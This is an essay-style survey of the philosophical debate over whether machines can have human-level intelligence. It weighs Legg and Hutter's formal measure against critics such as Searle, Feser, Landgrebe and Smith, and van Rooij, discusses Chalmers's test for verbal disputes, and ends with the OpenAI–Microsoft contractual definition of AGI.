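Edward Feser (2026) makes a similar case against current AI in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, a reply to four researchers who had argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. He thinks their definition is too broad, like the miner's definition of gold as a yellow metal. He also thinks it is circular, because it explains intelligence in terms of "cognitive" tasks without saying what makes a task cognitive.

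Feser also accuses them of confusing what intelligence is with what follows from it. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature, but these properties result from its chemical composition and are not what makes it water. He thinks abilities in mathematics, language and science likewise result from intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

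Υ isn't circular in this way, since its formula contains only programs, probabilities and rewards. But the other two complaints do apply. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by success, which Feser would regard as a result of intelligence, and a perfect simulation of intelligence would get the same score as real intelligence.

The first of Feser's two arguments about simulation is that a conversation test shows only what would lead people to judge a machine intelligent, not what would make it intelligent, because a good enough simulation would also pass. This is true, but it leaves open whether any particular machine is a simulation.

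Feser's second argument is meant to settle that by comparing computers to stage magicians. Magicians like Penn and Teller use sleight of hand and other ordinary methods, so however good their tricks become, everyone knows they are not doing real magic. Feser says that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, never to their meanings. The letters "love" usually express the concept of love, so a program that handles the letters well can produce sentences like a person's. More data and better algorithms make the simulation more convincing without adding any grasp of meaning. He regards this as a conceptual point about the method, so he doesn't count the machine's successes as evidence against it.

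The comparison with magic is weaker than it looks, because real magic excludes ordinary methods by definition, while the two sides dispute whether intelligence does. Brain cells also respond to chemicals and voltages, not to meanings. If that ruled out understanding, it would rule it out in people too, unless people think by something other than physical processes. Feser can accept that exception because he believes the human intellect is immaterial. Searle instead takes it as an empirical fact that certain brain processes produce understanding. Someone who accepts neither view needs another reason to treat brains and computers differently.

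Feser asks that a definition give people an independent way to find out who is right about machines. His own definition doesn't do this either, because people who disagree about whether a program is intelligent will also disagree about whether it forms concepts and reasons or only seems to.

### What Legg and Hutter reply

Legg and Hutter answered Block and Searle directly in 2007. They called their approach "unabashedly functional" and said that what matters in practice is how well something works. An agent with a very high Υ can succeed in a huge range of environments, and they wrote that they "simply do not care" whether it does this with a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

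Legg and Hutter reply to Searle that if understanding makes no measurable difference to performance, it is of no practical concern, and they aren't sure how anyone could define it. If it does make a difference in some well-defined situation, their measure Υ already captures it in part, because Υ covers all such situations. They say the same about consciousness, creativity, emotion and the soul. They don't deny that these things exist, but argue that any without a measurable effect don't matter for building powerful machines.

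This position is consistent, and it makes clear what a critic would have to show to get some kind of understanding included in the measure. But it can't persuade Block or Searle, because they reject its premise that only performance matters. Both try to refute that premise with cases in which the performance is perfect and something is still missing, so repeating the premise doesn't answer them. Searle would choose Legg and Hutter's first possibility and say that the lack of a measurable difference shows what is wrong with the measure.

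The objection also gives Legg and Hutter no reason to change the measure if they only want a target for engineering. But it does challenge their bolder claim that the equation captures the concept of machine intelligence. The first of the 12 desirable properties they list for a test or definition is validity, which they explain as capturing intelligence itself, "and not some related quantity". Block's objection is that Υ measures a related quantity. Saying that it doesn't matter how a machine works is a good answer if the goal is a useful machine, but it doesn't show that the measure is valid.

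Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, quotes a similar answer from the investment firm Sequoia, which defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and added that this wouldn't settle any philosophical debates. Briggs, who agrees with Feser, objects that even a straight line drawn through data points gives a prediction for a new case, and nobody thinks the line is intelligent. He also expects that philosophical arguments like Feser's won't convince people excited about AI.

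### Replacing a concept or changing the subject

Legg and Hutter could defend Υ as an explication, which Carnap described in 1950 as the replacement of a familiar concept with a more exact one. For example, people once applied the word "fish" to whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales because they could make many more generalisations about the animals it covered. Temperature similarly replaced judgements of how warm things feel. Carnap thought such replacements could be good or bad, but not true or false. He judged them by the four criteria that Wang borrows, which Υ meets to different degrees.

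Similarity requires that people be able to use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though large differences are allowed. Υ does fairly well, because Legg and Hutter built it from experts' definitions and it ranks simple learning programs sensibly. It conflicts with most people's judgement about Block's table, but this doesn't disqualify it as an explication, just as excluding whales didn't disqualify the new concept of fish.

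**Exactness** requires clear rules for using the new concept. Υ has an exact formula, which gives every agent a definite score once someone chooses a reference machine, even though nobody can calculate that score.

A new concept should be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state general laws or prove theorems. Υ has been fruitful in mathematics, where it is closely connected with the theory of AIXI. Legg and Hutter also mention a possible result that would interest sceptics. If someone proved that no feasible machine could exceed a certain Υ, and people scored higher, human thought would have to involve something that no computer can do. Υ has been much less fruitful outside mathematics, because no one has measured it for a person or a real machine.

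**Simplicity.** Carnap considered this the least important criterion. Υ fits on one line, although the idea of Kolmogorov complexity takes some explaining.

Υ is therefore a respectable explication for the theory of ideal agents, but a less proven one for psychology. Block had anticipated this defence. He allowed that someone might offer the capacity for sensible conversation as a "rational reconstruction" of the vague everyday concept of intelligence, to be judged by its usefulness in later theories. But he replied that nobody had given any reason to expect it to be useful. Legg and Hutter can at least point to their theorems as a reason to think Υ is useful.

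P. F. Strawson raised a more general objection to Carnap's method in 1963. He argued that if a person has a philosophical problem about an everyday concept, replacing it with a scientific concept changes the subject instead of solving the problem. Strawson compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, handy for many purposes, but that some jobs need a more specialised tool.

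Replacing a familiar description with a precise definition changes the subject in some cases but not in others. A miner who wonders whether he has found gold should be happy to replace "yellow metal" with the chemist's definition, the element with 79 protons in each atom. This doesn't change the subject, because the new definition identifies what he was trying to find all along and explains gold's colour and weight. Legg and Hutter's formula, Υ, can't do the same for the sceptic, who wants to know what produces an agent's success. They deliberately left out the agent's inner workings, so Υ measures success without explaining it. Sceptics who propose their own definitions, as Landgrebe and Smith do, face the same difficulty, since a functionalist can accuse them of changing the subject too.

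### How philosophers divide

In October and November 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world who mostly publish in English to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it. One optional question was whether the Chinese room understands. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,031 people gave an answer, not counting those who skipped the question or didn't know enough about it.

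| Answer | Share of the 1,031 |
|---|---|
| Accept or lean towards "doesn't understand" | 67.12% |
| Accept or lean towards "understands" | 17.85% |
| Other | 15.13% |

These philosophers therefore agree with Searle about the room by nearly four to one. The sample was not random, because fewer than a quarter of those invited finished the survey. The survey also predates ChatGPT by two years, so it can't show whether talking to such systems has changed anyone's mind.

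People can agree with Searle about the room without being sceptical about all machines. PhilPapers also asked which groups have at least some conscious members. Of the 1,092 people who answered, 39.19% accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems, and 26.83% rejected or leaned against including them. Consciousness is not the same as understanding or intelligence, and the two questions had slightly different respondents. But if the two sets of respondents were alike, at least 40% of the philosophers denied that the room understands without ruling out that a future AI could be conscious.

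## The objection that no machine can perform well enough

Unlike Searle, some sceptics expect machines to fail, and several have tried to prove that no computer can perform as well as a person.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these attempts starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never yields a contradiction. For any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". A consistent system can't prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued in 1961, and Penrose later, that for every machine that reasons by following such a system's rules, there is therefore a sentence that the machine can never prove but a person can see is true.

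The weak point is the premise that people can always see that G is true, not Gödel's theorem itself, which nobody disputes. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, calls this premise problematic. To know that G is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. A system that captured all of someone's mathematical reasoning would be enormously complicated and might well be inconsistent, because people make mistakes. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) reports that Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman were among those who worried about assuming that people are infallible. The paper proposes a new theorem meant to avoid this assumption, but accepts that earlier theorems needed it.

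So Lucas and Penrose's argument depends on a claim about human abilities that Gödel never proved. Simon adds that even if they were right, coping with the everyday world might require only abilities that a computer can have.

### What Landgrebe and Smith mean by intelligence

In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith rely on a definition of intelligence from Max Scheler, a German philosopher who wrote in the 1920s, rather than on Gödel. Under this definition, an animal behaves intelligently when it responds suddenly and appropriately, without training or trial and error, to a situation that is new to it and untypical for its species. Landgrebe and Smith credit crows and rabbits with this kind of intelligence and say that no computer will ever have it. They say people also have "objectifying intelligence", which lets them think abstractly and plan things as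 far from instinct as a submarine.

Scheler's definition concerns behaviour, so in that respect it is closer to Legg and Hutter's than to anything in Searle. But the two definitions differ over which behaviour counts as intelligent. An agent that learns by trial and error can score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, while Scheler would not call trial and error intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith also criticise Υ directly in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), calling the formula too weak to describe even an insect. They object that it leaves out active perception. A predator watches its prey and follows it through changing surroundings, and they think the "static variable μ" captures none of this. They also object that rewards in nature are too erratic for the formula, and that nobody could use it to specify even the rewards a fruit fly meets.

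Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about μ rests on a misreading of the formula. An environment in Legg and Hutter's sense can respond to everything that has happened so far, so μ can stand for a single program that simulates both a fleeing animal and the changing ground around it. Landgrebe and Smith also say that the sum covers the environments an agent can cope with, such as the games that DeepMind's program AlphaZero can play, although they add that a universal agent would need all environments. In fact Υ covers the same full set of environments for every agent, which is why a specialist scores badly. The complaint about rewards is more serious. If no computable process could produce the rewards that animals meet in nature, Υ would leave out the environments that matter most.

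The 2021 paper replaces Υ with a requirement from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that a machine should be able to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. Landgrebe and Smith had objected in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that defining intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments would make a 1 mm worm with 302 neurons intelligent, because the worm can reproduce in a compost heap. The same worm seems to meet Brooks's requirement, which makes the two papers fit together awkwardly. Still, Landgrebe and Smith's choice of such a low standard is sensible, because if machines can't reach the level of an ant, they can't reach the human level either.

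### From complex systems to the impossibility of AGI

The main argument depends on Landgrebe and Smith's distinction between logic systems and complex systems. People can use logic and the laws of physics to predict the behaviour of logic systems, such as a toaster or the solar system. Complex systems, such as the weather and all living things, have properties that prevent this. Landgrebe and Smith list seven of these properties, and think that any one of them makes a system complex and that organisms have them all. The examples here come mostly from their essay on Sam Harris.

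| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | New kinds of parts and interactions can appear at any time | Someone coins a new word |
| Element-dependent interactions | How parts interact depends on what they are, so behaviour is irregular and hard to repeat | The stock market |
| Force overlay | Several forces act at once and may affect each other | A guest who wants to lose weight is offered a chocolate éclair |
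| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the system's possible states don't predict what it will do | Living things, unlike gas in a sealed container |
| Drivenness | The system uses energy and doesn't settle into equilibrium | An animal living on plants |
| Context-dependence | Behaviour changes with the surroundings | A person in different company |
| Chaos | Differences too small to measure can have large effects later | The neurons in a brain |

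The éclair is a loose illustration. In the book, as Simon explains it, force overlay concerns the four basic forces of physics.

With this distinction in place, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
3. To build a machine with human-level intelligence, people would need a model of that system good enough to reproduce its behaviour.
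4. Nobody can obtain such a model of a complex system.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

The argument may depend on an ambiguity in the word "complex". Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that the book comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. That definition makes the fourth step true automatically, but someone then has to show that the brain is complex in this sense. If "complex" just means having the seven properties, the brain is plausibly complex, but the fourth step needs support.

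Most of the support for this objection comes from non-ergodicity. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) explains the idea with a gamble borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players should grow by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5% a round. Almost everyone eventually loses nearly everything, while a few lucky players keep the average rising. The process is non-ergodic because the average across many players differs from what a single player experiences over time.

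The usual guarantee that a trained machine-learning program will work on new cases assumes that those cases come from the same probability distribution as the training data, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic and will always produce cases that no sample could represent. Their 2021 paper gives the example of a self-driving car that meets a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball. Even a program that made no mistakes in training would have no guarantee of doing well here.

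But the gamble is easy to model exactly, with one coin and two numbers. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple case doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, something besides non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model. A program may also succeed without any guarantee that it will, as a human driver may when a child runs into the road.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists about the mind, and they don't claim that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone knew its equations and starting state. They argue that nobody can find these out for a brain, which has around 10^26 interacting particles. This concession weakens their objection to Υ, because Legg and Hutter's sum includes every computable environment, whether or not anyone can write the program for it. The natural world could therefore still belong in the sum.

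### The critics and the replies

In 2024 the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* published a symposium on the book, with a reply by Landgrebe and Smith. The contributors had read the first edition, which came out a few months before ChatGPT, but Landgrebe and Smith kept the same core argument in the second edition.

Rapaport accuses Landgrebe and Smith of confusing what nobody knows how to do with what nobody could ever do. Mathematicians can prove that something is impossible in the second sense, as Turing did when he showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith say that the impossibility they claim also holds for "a priori reasons of mathematics", but Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. He finds only a survey of existing methods that don't work and the opinions of the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman that the necessary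 revolution in mathematics won't happen. People could have said the same about physics before Newton. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

Landgrebe and Smith's own statements support him. In the 2021 paper they accepted that suitable methods might be developed if mathematics and physics were fundamentally transformed. When the first edition appeared, the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) quoted Smith as saying that success would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus, and that "We are not holding our breath." In their reply to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith attribute the limit to the foundations of human mathematical skill, which they think are almost certainly biological and suited only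 to describing regularities. In 2026 they wrote that they do not think the human mind can create the required mathematics, even with the help of optimisation algorithms.

These are empirical claims about how good people are at mathematics. They might be true, but none of the theorems that Landgrebe and Smith cite establishes them.

Rapaport's other main objection is that intelligence doesn't require a perfect model of the brain. People cope with incomplete models of the world, drive imperfectly and miss puns, so a machine would only have to perform within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith reply that their argument doesn't depend on perfection. They say nobody knows how to model, "at any level of exactness", even a parrot that immediately solves a new problem it meets while looking for food.

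Each side is partly right. Rapaport takes "adequate" in the book to mean perfect, but Simon quotes a definition from the book that allows an adequate model to contain errors, as long as they don't matter for the model's purpose. But if errors are allowed, Landgrebe and Smith have to show that no achievable approximation could be good enough. They accept that useful partial models of complex systems exist, and in 2026 they gave language models as an example. How well such models can perform is a question for experiment.

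Landgrebe and Smith chose conversation as their own test case. In the 2019 paper they argued that AGI is impossible because it would have to be able to hold a human conversation on any subject, and no mathematical model of conversation is possible. They thought people vary their use of language so much that nobody could ever collect enough data to train a machine. Two years later they observed that chatbots still couldn't smoothly book a room or a flight. Language models have since learned to converse fluently on a vast range of subjects, without anyone writing a complete theory of conversation first. Landgrebe and Smith said in the symposium that ChatGPT had changed nothing. In their view it only computes likely continuations of a text, doesn't understand what it produces, and can't hold a conversation that meets people's psychological needs.

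Someone who denies that a machine can perform well enough has to name something it will fail to do. If the machine then does it and the sceptic replies that the machine doesn't understand, the sceptic has moved to a different objection, which is Searle's.

Landgrebe and Smith make the same shift in their exchange with Simon. Their book briefly argues that a program running on a computer can only model a logic system, because the computer is one. Simon answers that this confuses a model with the thing it represents. In the Game of Life, for instance, a few fixed rules turn the squares of a grid on and off, yet one has to run the program to see what will happen. Landgrebe and Smith reply that producing output like a complex system's doesn't make something a complex system, and that ChatGPT's human-sounding text doesn't make it one either. That is true, but a machine could perform as well as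 a brain without being the same kind of system.

Simon also examines the argument that human brains must be doing something computers can't, because the world is full of complex systems that no computer can model adequately and yet people cope with them. He objects that "cope" has two meanings. If it means doing as well as someone with an accurate model would, people don't cope. For example, they can't tell whether it will rain at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. If "cope" means muddling through with rules of thumb, nobody has shown that a computer couldn't do that too.

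Landgrebe and Smith disown this argument and agree that it is flawed, but they seem to need something like it. In 2026 they wrote that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. The lack of a full model shows that machines can't be intelligent only if a computer would need such a model to do the same.

Simon's remaining objection is that a machine might have human-level intelligence without ever reproducing a particular person's decisions. Similarly, meteorologists can simulate a realistic hurricane, though nobody can predict weeks in advance which houses a particular hurricane will hit. Simon compares such a machine to a 1980s drum machine, which people used to make music even though it couldn't reproduce all the subtle timing of a human drummer.

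### A theorem about learning from examples

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, so Rapaport's complaint that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof doesn't apply to them. They consider it useful to think of human cognition as a form of computation, but they deny that anyone could feasibly produce a human-like machine by training it on examples of human behaviour. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, reported on a talk in which Iris van Rooij called the attempt to build such machines "Makeism" and recommended using computer models as theories of the mind instead.

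The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw examples from a probability distribution, D, and each example consists of a situation and what a person did in it. The task is to find a program, no longer than a given length, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance would predict. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the condition as:

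Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that are human-like in that situation. If there are 100 possible behaviours and 5 of them are human-like, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin, ε, which can be small but must not shrink too fast as the situations get larger. The engineer's method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

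Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is *intractable*. In technical terms it is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists generally believe have none. (Nobody has proved that belief, which is the famous conjecture that P ≠ NP.)

The proof uses a puzzle that computer scientists already knew to be hard. Someone supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to find out which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour, one could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours". If it produced a program that beat chance on fresh examples, the labels would be predictable, and if it kept failing,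 they would not be. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replies that D changes meaning between the problem and the proof. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D describes how people behave in real situations. In the proof, it can be any distribution from which a computer could efficiently draw samples, including one with labels produced by a cryptographic function, whose output is meant to look patternless. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, given the usual assumption about hard problems, but not that the distribution of human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

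He illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If one replaces "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", the same reasoning would show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify these pictures, although computers learned to do so years ago. The reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Human behaviour, like photographs, is full of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A learning method can have built-in biases that suit such structure, as did the networks that first performed very well on ImageNet. Guerzhoy connects this with the No Free Lunch theorems, which imply that no method is necessarily better than another on an arbitrary problem.

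Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people carry out algorithms, such as those for encrypting messages, so an observer can find no pattern in some human behaviour. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for such work. If the examples include what they write down, learning may become much easier. Otherwise, the task may amount to guessing the output of a secret code, which is impossible but not very interesting, because failing to guess someone else's secret code doesn't make a person unintelligent.

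Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that the real task is at least as hard as the one in their proof, because Dr. Ingenia works in better conditions than any real engineer. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task easier in some respects but harder in another, by requiring a method that works for any distribution. He does not claim that human behaviour is learnable, only that nobody has proved it isn't.

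His objection seems right. Neerlandistiek's summary of the talk similarly describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but real learning methods do make such assumptions. To conclude from the theorem that learning can't produce human-like AI, van Rooij and colleagues must also assume that human behaviour is about as hard to learn as the worst cases, which they haven't proved.

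### Whom the arguments have persuaded

Nobody seems to have surveyed the readers of these arguments, but the published reactions divide much as one would expect. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), the Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland endorses Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI and thinks it shows that Dreyfus was basically right. The philosopher Robert Hanna calls their book "formally airtight, and absolutely convincing" on the publisher's page for the second edition. Rapaport, who has long worked on AI, concludes that Landgrebe and Smith offer only pessimism.

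The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) went looking for the best book-length technical argument against imminent, world-ending AI. The reviewer saw some merit in the points about complexity but came away "much less convinced" than Landgrebe and Smith would have liked, because their argument rests on several open questions, such as whether any mathematics could fully model a complex system.

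Believers in machine intelligence can therefore treat these arguments much as sceptics treat Υ, accepting the mathematics but rejecting the premise that connects it to intelligence. Hutter's proof that AIXI has the highest possible Υ impresses only people who already agree that intelligence is success across many environments. Gödel's theorem counts against machine intelligence only if people can always recognise the truth of the sentences that machines can't prove, and the theorem about Dr. Ingenia counts against it only if human behaviour is exceptionally hard to learn.

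No experiment can refute the premise that supports Υ, because it is a definition. But the sceptics' premises are mostly empirical, so a machine that performed well enough would count against them. Landgrebe and Smith even predict that constantly renewed tests will show that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training material. The new theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 are evidence against this prediction.

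## The view that the dispute is about a word

Followers of Searle and followers of Landgrebe and Smith both say that machines are not intelligent, but they mean different things by it. Some people conclude that much of the quarrel is over the word "intelligence", and that everyone would do better without it.

### Turing's replacement for the question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started with the question "Can machines think?" and gave it up within a paragraph. To answer it, he would have needed to define "machine" and "think". If he took the definitions from ordinary usage, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game instead of offering better definitions.

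In the original game, a man and a woman type answers to an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. People can find that out by playing the game, whatever they mean by "think". This goes further than an explication, because Turing set the old word aside instead of trying to sharpen it.

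Later in the paper Turing called the original question too meaningless to deserve discussion, but he predicted that by the end of the twentieth century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Feser still denied that machines think in 2026. The prediction also doesn't distinguish between two reasons for such a change. People might start saying that machines think because they had learned something about machines, or because the word's meaning had widened, as the meaning of "fly" widened to cover aeroplanes. Searle could accept the wider meaning and still deny that the machine understands anything.

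The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was more dismissive. In 1984 he compared asking whether machines can think to asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers don't usually say that submarines swim, but this is a fact about English, and nobody disagrees about what submarines do. The comparison works only if sceptics and believers also agree about what machines do.

### Asking the question without the word

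In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers describes a way to check whether a dispute is about a word. He begins with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel are at each point, so whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left.

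Chalmers calls a dispute *verbal* if it arises entirely because the parties disagree about what some expression means. It is partly verbal if they also disagree about the world.

It is often hard to say exactly what people mean by a word, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't require definitions. He calls it the method of elimination:

1. Bar the disputed word, along with its obvious synonyms.
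2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth bears on the original dispute. Roughly, settling the new sentence either way should lead reasonable people to settle the old one too.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was probably about more than the word. If there isn't, it was probably verbal.

People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about if they stop using the word "planet", but a dispute over whether a man is a murderer can continue without the word "murderer", because people can still disagree about whether he used the knife.

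Chalmers proposes the subscript gambit for questions of the form "What is X?", giving each proposed definition its own label. In the debate over free will, freedom₁ might be the ability to do what one wants, and freedom₂ the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The parties then check whether they still disagree, for instance about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂.

The test's result depends on who is arguing, since two people may have a verbal dispute over a sentence that others have a real dispute about. The test also has an exception, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language had only one moral word, "good", people barred from using it could not state their moral disagreements but would still have them. Chalmers thinks this is rare in English and affects only very basic concepts.

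Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays helped to found the online rationalist community, gave similar advice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). He took the name from a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Two people might argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there. If they can't use the word "sound", one will talk about vibrations in the air and the other about the experience of hearing, and they will probably find that they agree about both. Rationalist writers now routinely suggest "tabooing" a word when an argument stalls.

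### Four descriptions of one machine

Suppose a company builds a program that converses fluently, writes software and proves new theorems, but is bad at learning a job over several months. Four people describe it without using "intelligent", "clever" or "think", though they may still use "understand" for now.

| Speaker | What they still assert |
|---|---|
| Functionalist | It succeeds at a very wide range of tasks, later programs will succeed at more, and how they do it has no practical importance |
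| Follower of Searle | Perhaps it will succeed at everything, but it doesn't understand a word, and no program could understand anything just by running |
| Follower of Landgrebe and Smith | It will fail in situations unlike its training material, and so will every later program |
| Sceptic about present methods | It will go on failing at long-term learning until someone finds a different method, which is possible |

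The functionalist and the follower of Landgrebe and Smith still disagree about almost everything they disagreed about before. They expect different results from the same experiments, so they could list some tests and bet on the outcomes. The sceptic about present methods would bet the same way as the follower of Landgrebe and Smith on this program, but not on all its successors.

They would need to word the bets carefully. If the program solved a strange new problem, the follower of Landgrebe and Smith might say that the problem resembled the training material after all, and the two would be arguing about the word "unlike". Chalmers advises repeating the procedure in such cases and barring that word too. For example, they could agree in advance on a set of problems that nobody had published before the company trained the program.

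Whether a follower of Searle really disagrees with a functionalist depends on which functionalist it is. Legg and Hutter, for example, don't deny that understanding exists, only that it matters in practice apart from its effect on performance. Let intelligence₁ be success across many environments, and intelligence₂ be success that comes from understanding. Both sides could then accept that a machine might have intelligence₁ without intelligence₂. They would still disagree about which deserves more attention, but much of their dispute over "intelligence" would disappear.

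McDermott's disagreement with Searle goes deeper, because McDermott takes seriously the idea that an accurate program model of a person would have beliefs and thoughts. They would still disagree about this if they barred the word "intelligent". If they also barred "understand", they could argue about whether the word "hamburger" means anything to the program, and if they barred "means", about whether the program has any experiences. Eventually they might run out of words, either because nothing was left to disagree about or because they had no other words for a disagreement that remained (vocabulary exhaustion). Chalmers's test can't distinguish these two cases.

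The verbal view is right about some pairs of people but not others. In-principle sceptics can make their main claims without using the word "intelligence", so they could accept Υ as its definition and remain just as sceptical.

### Why people fight over the word

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, points out that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. People who argue about intelligence seldom do this. Part of the reason, according to Chalmers, is that a word can matter in its own right when a law or contract contains it, or when it carries approval or blame. Even after a philosopher has separated several senses of "torture", whether a community calls an act torture may still change how people regard it.

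In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson described a technique that exploits this. A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keeps its emotional force, and so redirects people's attitudes. In one of his examples, a community admires "cultured" people, meaning those who have read widely and know the arts. Someone then announces that the true meaning of culture is imaginative sensitivity. If the others accept this, they will start to admire sensitive people who have read very little. Stevenson thought the words "true" and "real" were often signs of such a definition.

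The sceptic's remark that a program lacks *real* intelligence fits this description. So does Legg and Hutter's equation, if they offer it as the meaning of "intelligence", because it would give the word's prestige to anything that collects enough reward. This doesn't prove bad faith on either side. But a sceptic can follow every step of the mathematics and still refuse the definition, because accepting it would also mean accepting a view about what deserves admiration.

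The British philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that disputes over some words were both endless and reasonable. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he imagined a sport without points, in which the champions are the team that plays best. One team's supporters admire speed and another's admire accuracy, so each group keeps insisting that its own team are the true champions. He thought that art, democracy and social justice were like this. Each is a valued achievement with several parts, people weigh the parts differently, and no general principle shows whose weighting is right. Gallie believed the arguments were still worth having because they can improve what people produce and occasionally give someone a good reason to change sides.

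Intelligence fits much of Gallie's account. "Intelligent" is usually praise, and the rival definitions mostly emphasise different parts of a complex ability, such as breadth of success, efficient learning or abstract thought. Intelligence fits less well with his requirement that rival users of a word trace their use to an exemplar whose authority they all accept. The obvious exemplar is human intelligence, but Legg and Hutter tried not to depend on it.

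Gallie and Stevenson explain why nobody wants to give up the word "intelligence", which can affect whether people trust a machine, fear it or think it deserves consideration. Neither account bears on whether the machine understands anything or how well it will perform.

### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the meaning of "artificial general intelligence". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes an agreement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to say AGI had arrived, and Microsoft had one to deny it.

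OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Willison points out, a contract needs something more concrete. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed agreement from the previous year used a test based on profit. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Like Turing, the companies had replaced a hard question with one that people could answer, but the new question did not closely match the charter's definition. A system that did most human work could make little profit if competition were fierce, and a narrow program that was very good at trading shares might make a fortune.

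OpenAI (2025) announced a different arrangement that October, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved AGI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments would end once the panel verified the claim. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The companies had already made the word less important in other ways, since Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran to 2032 and included models developed after AGI. In February 2026 they said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

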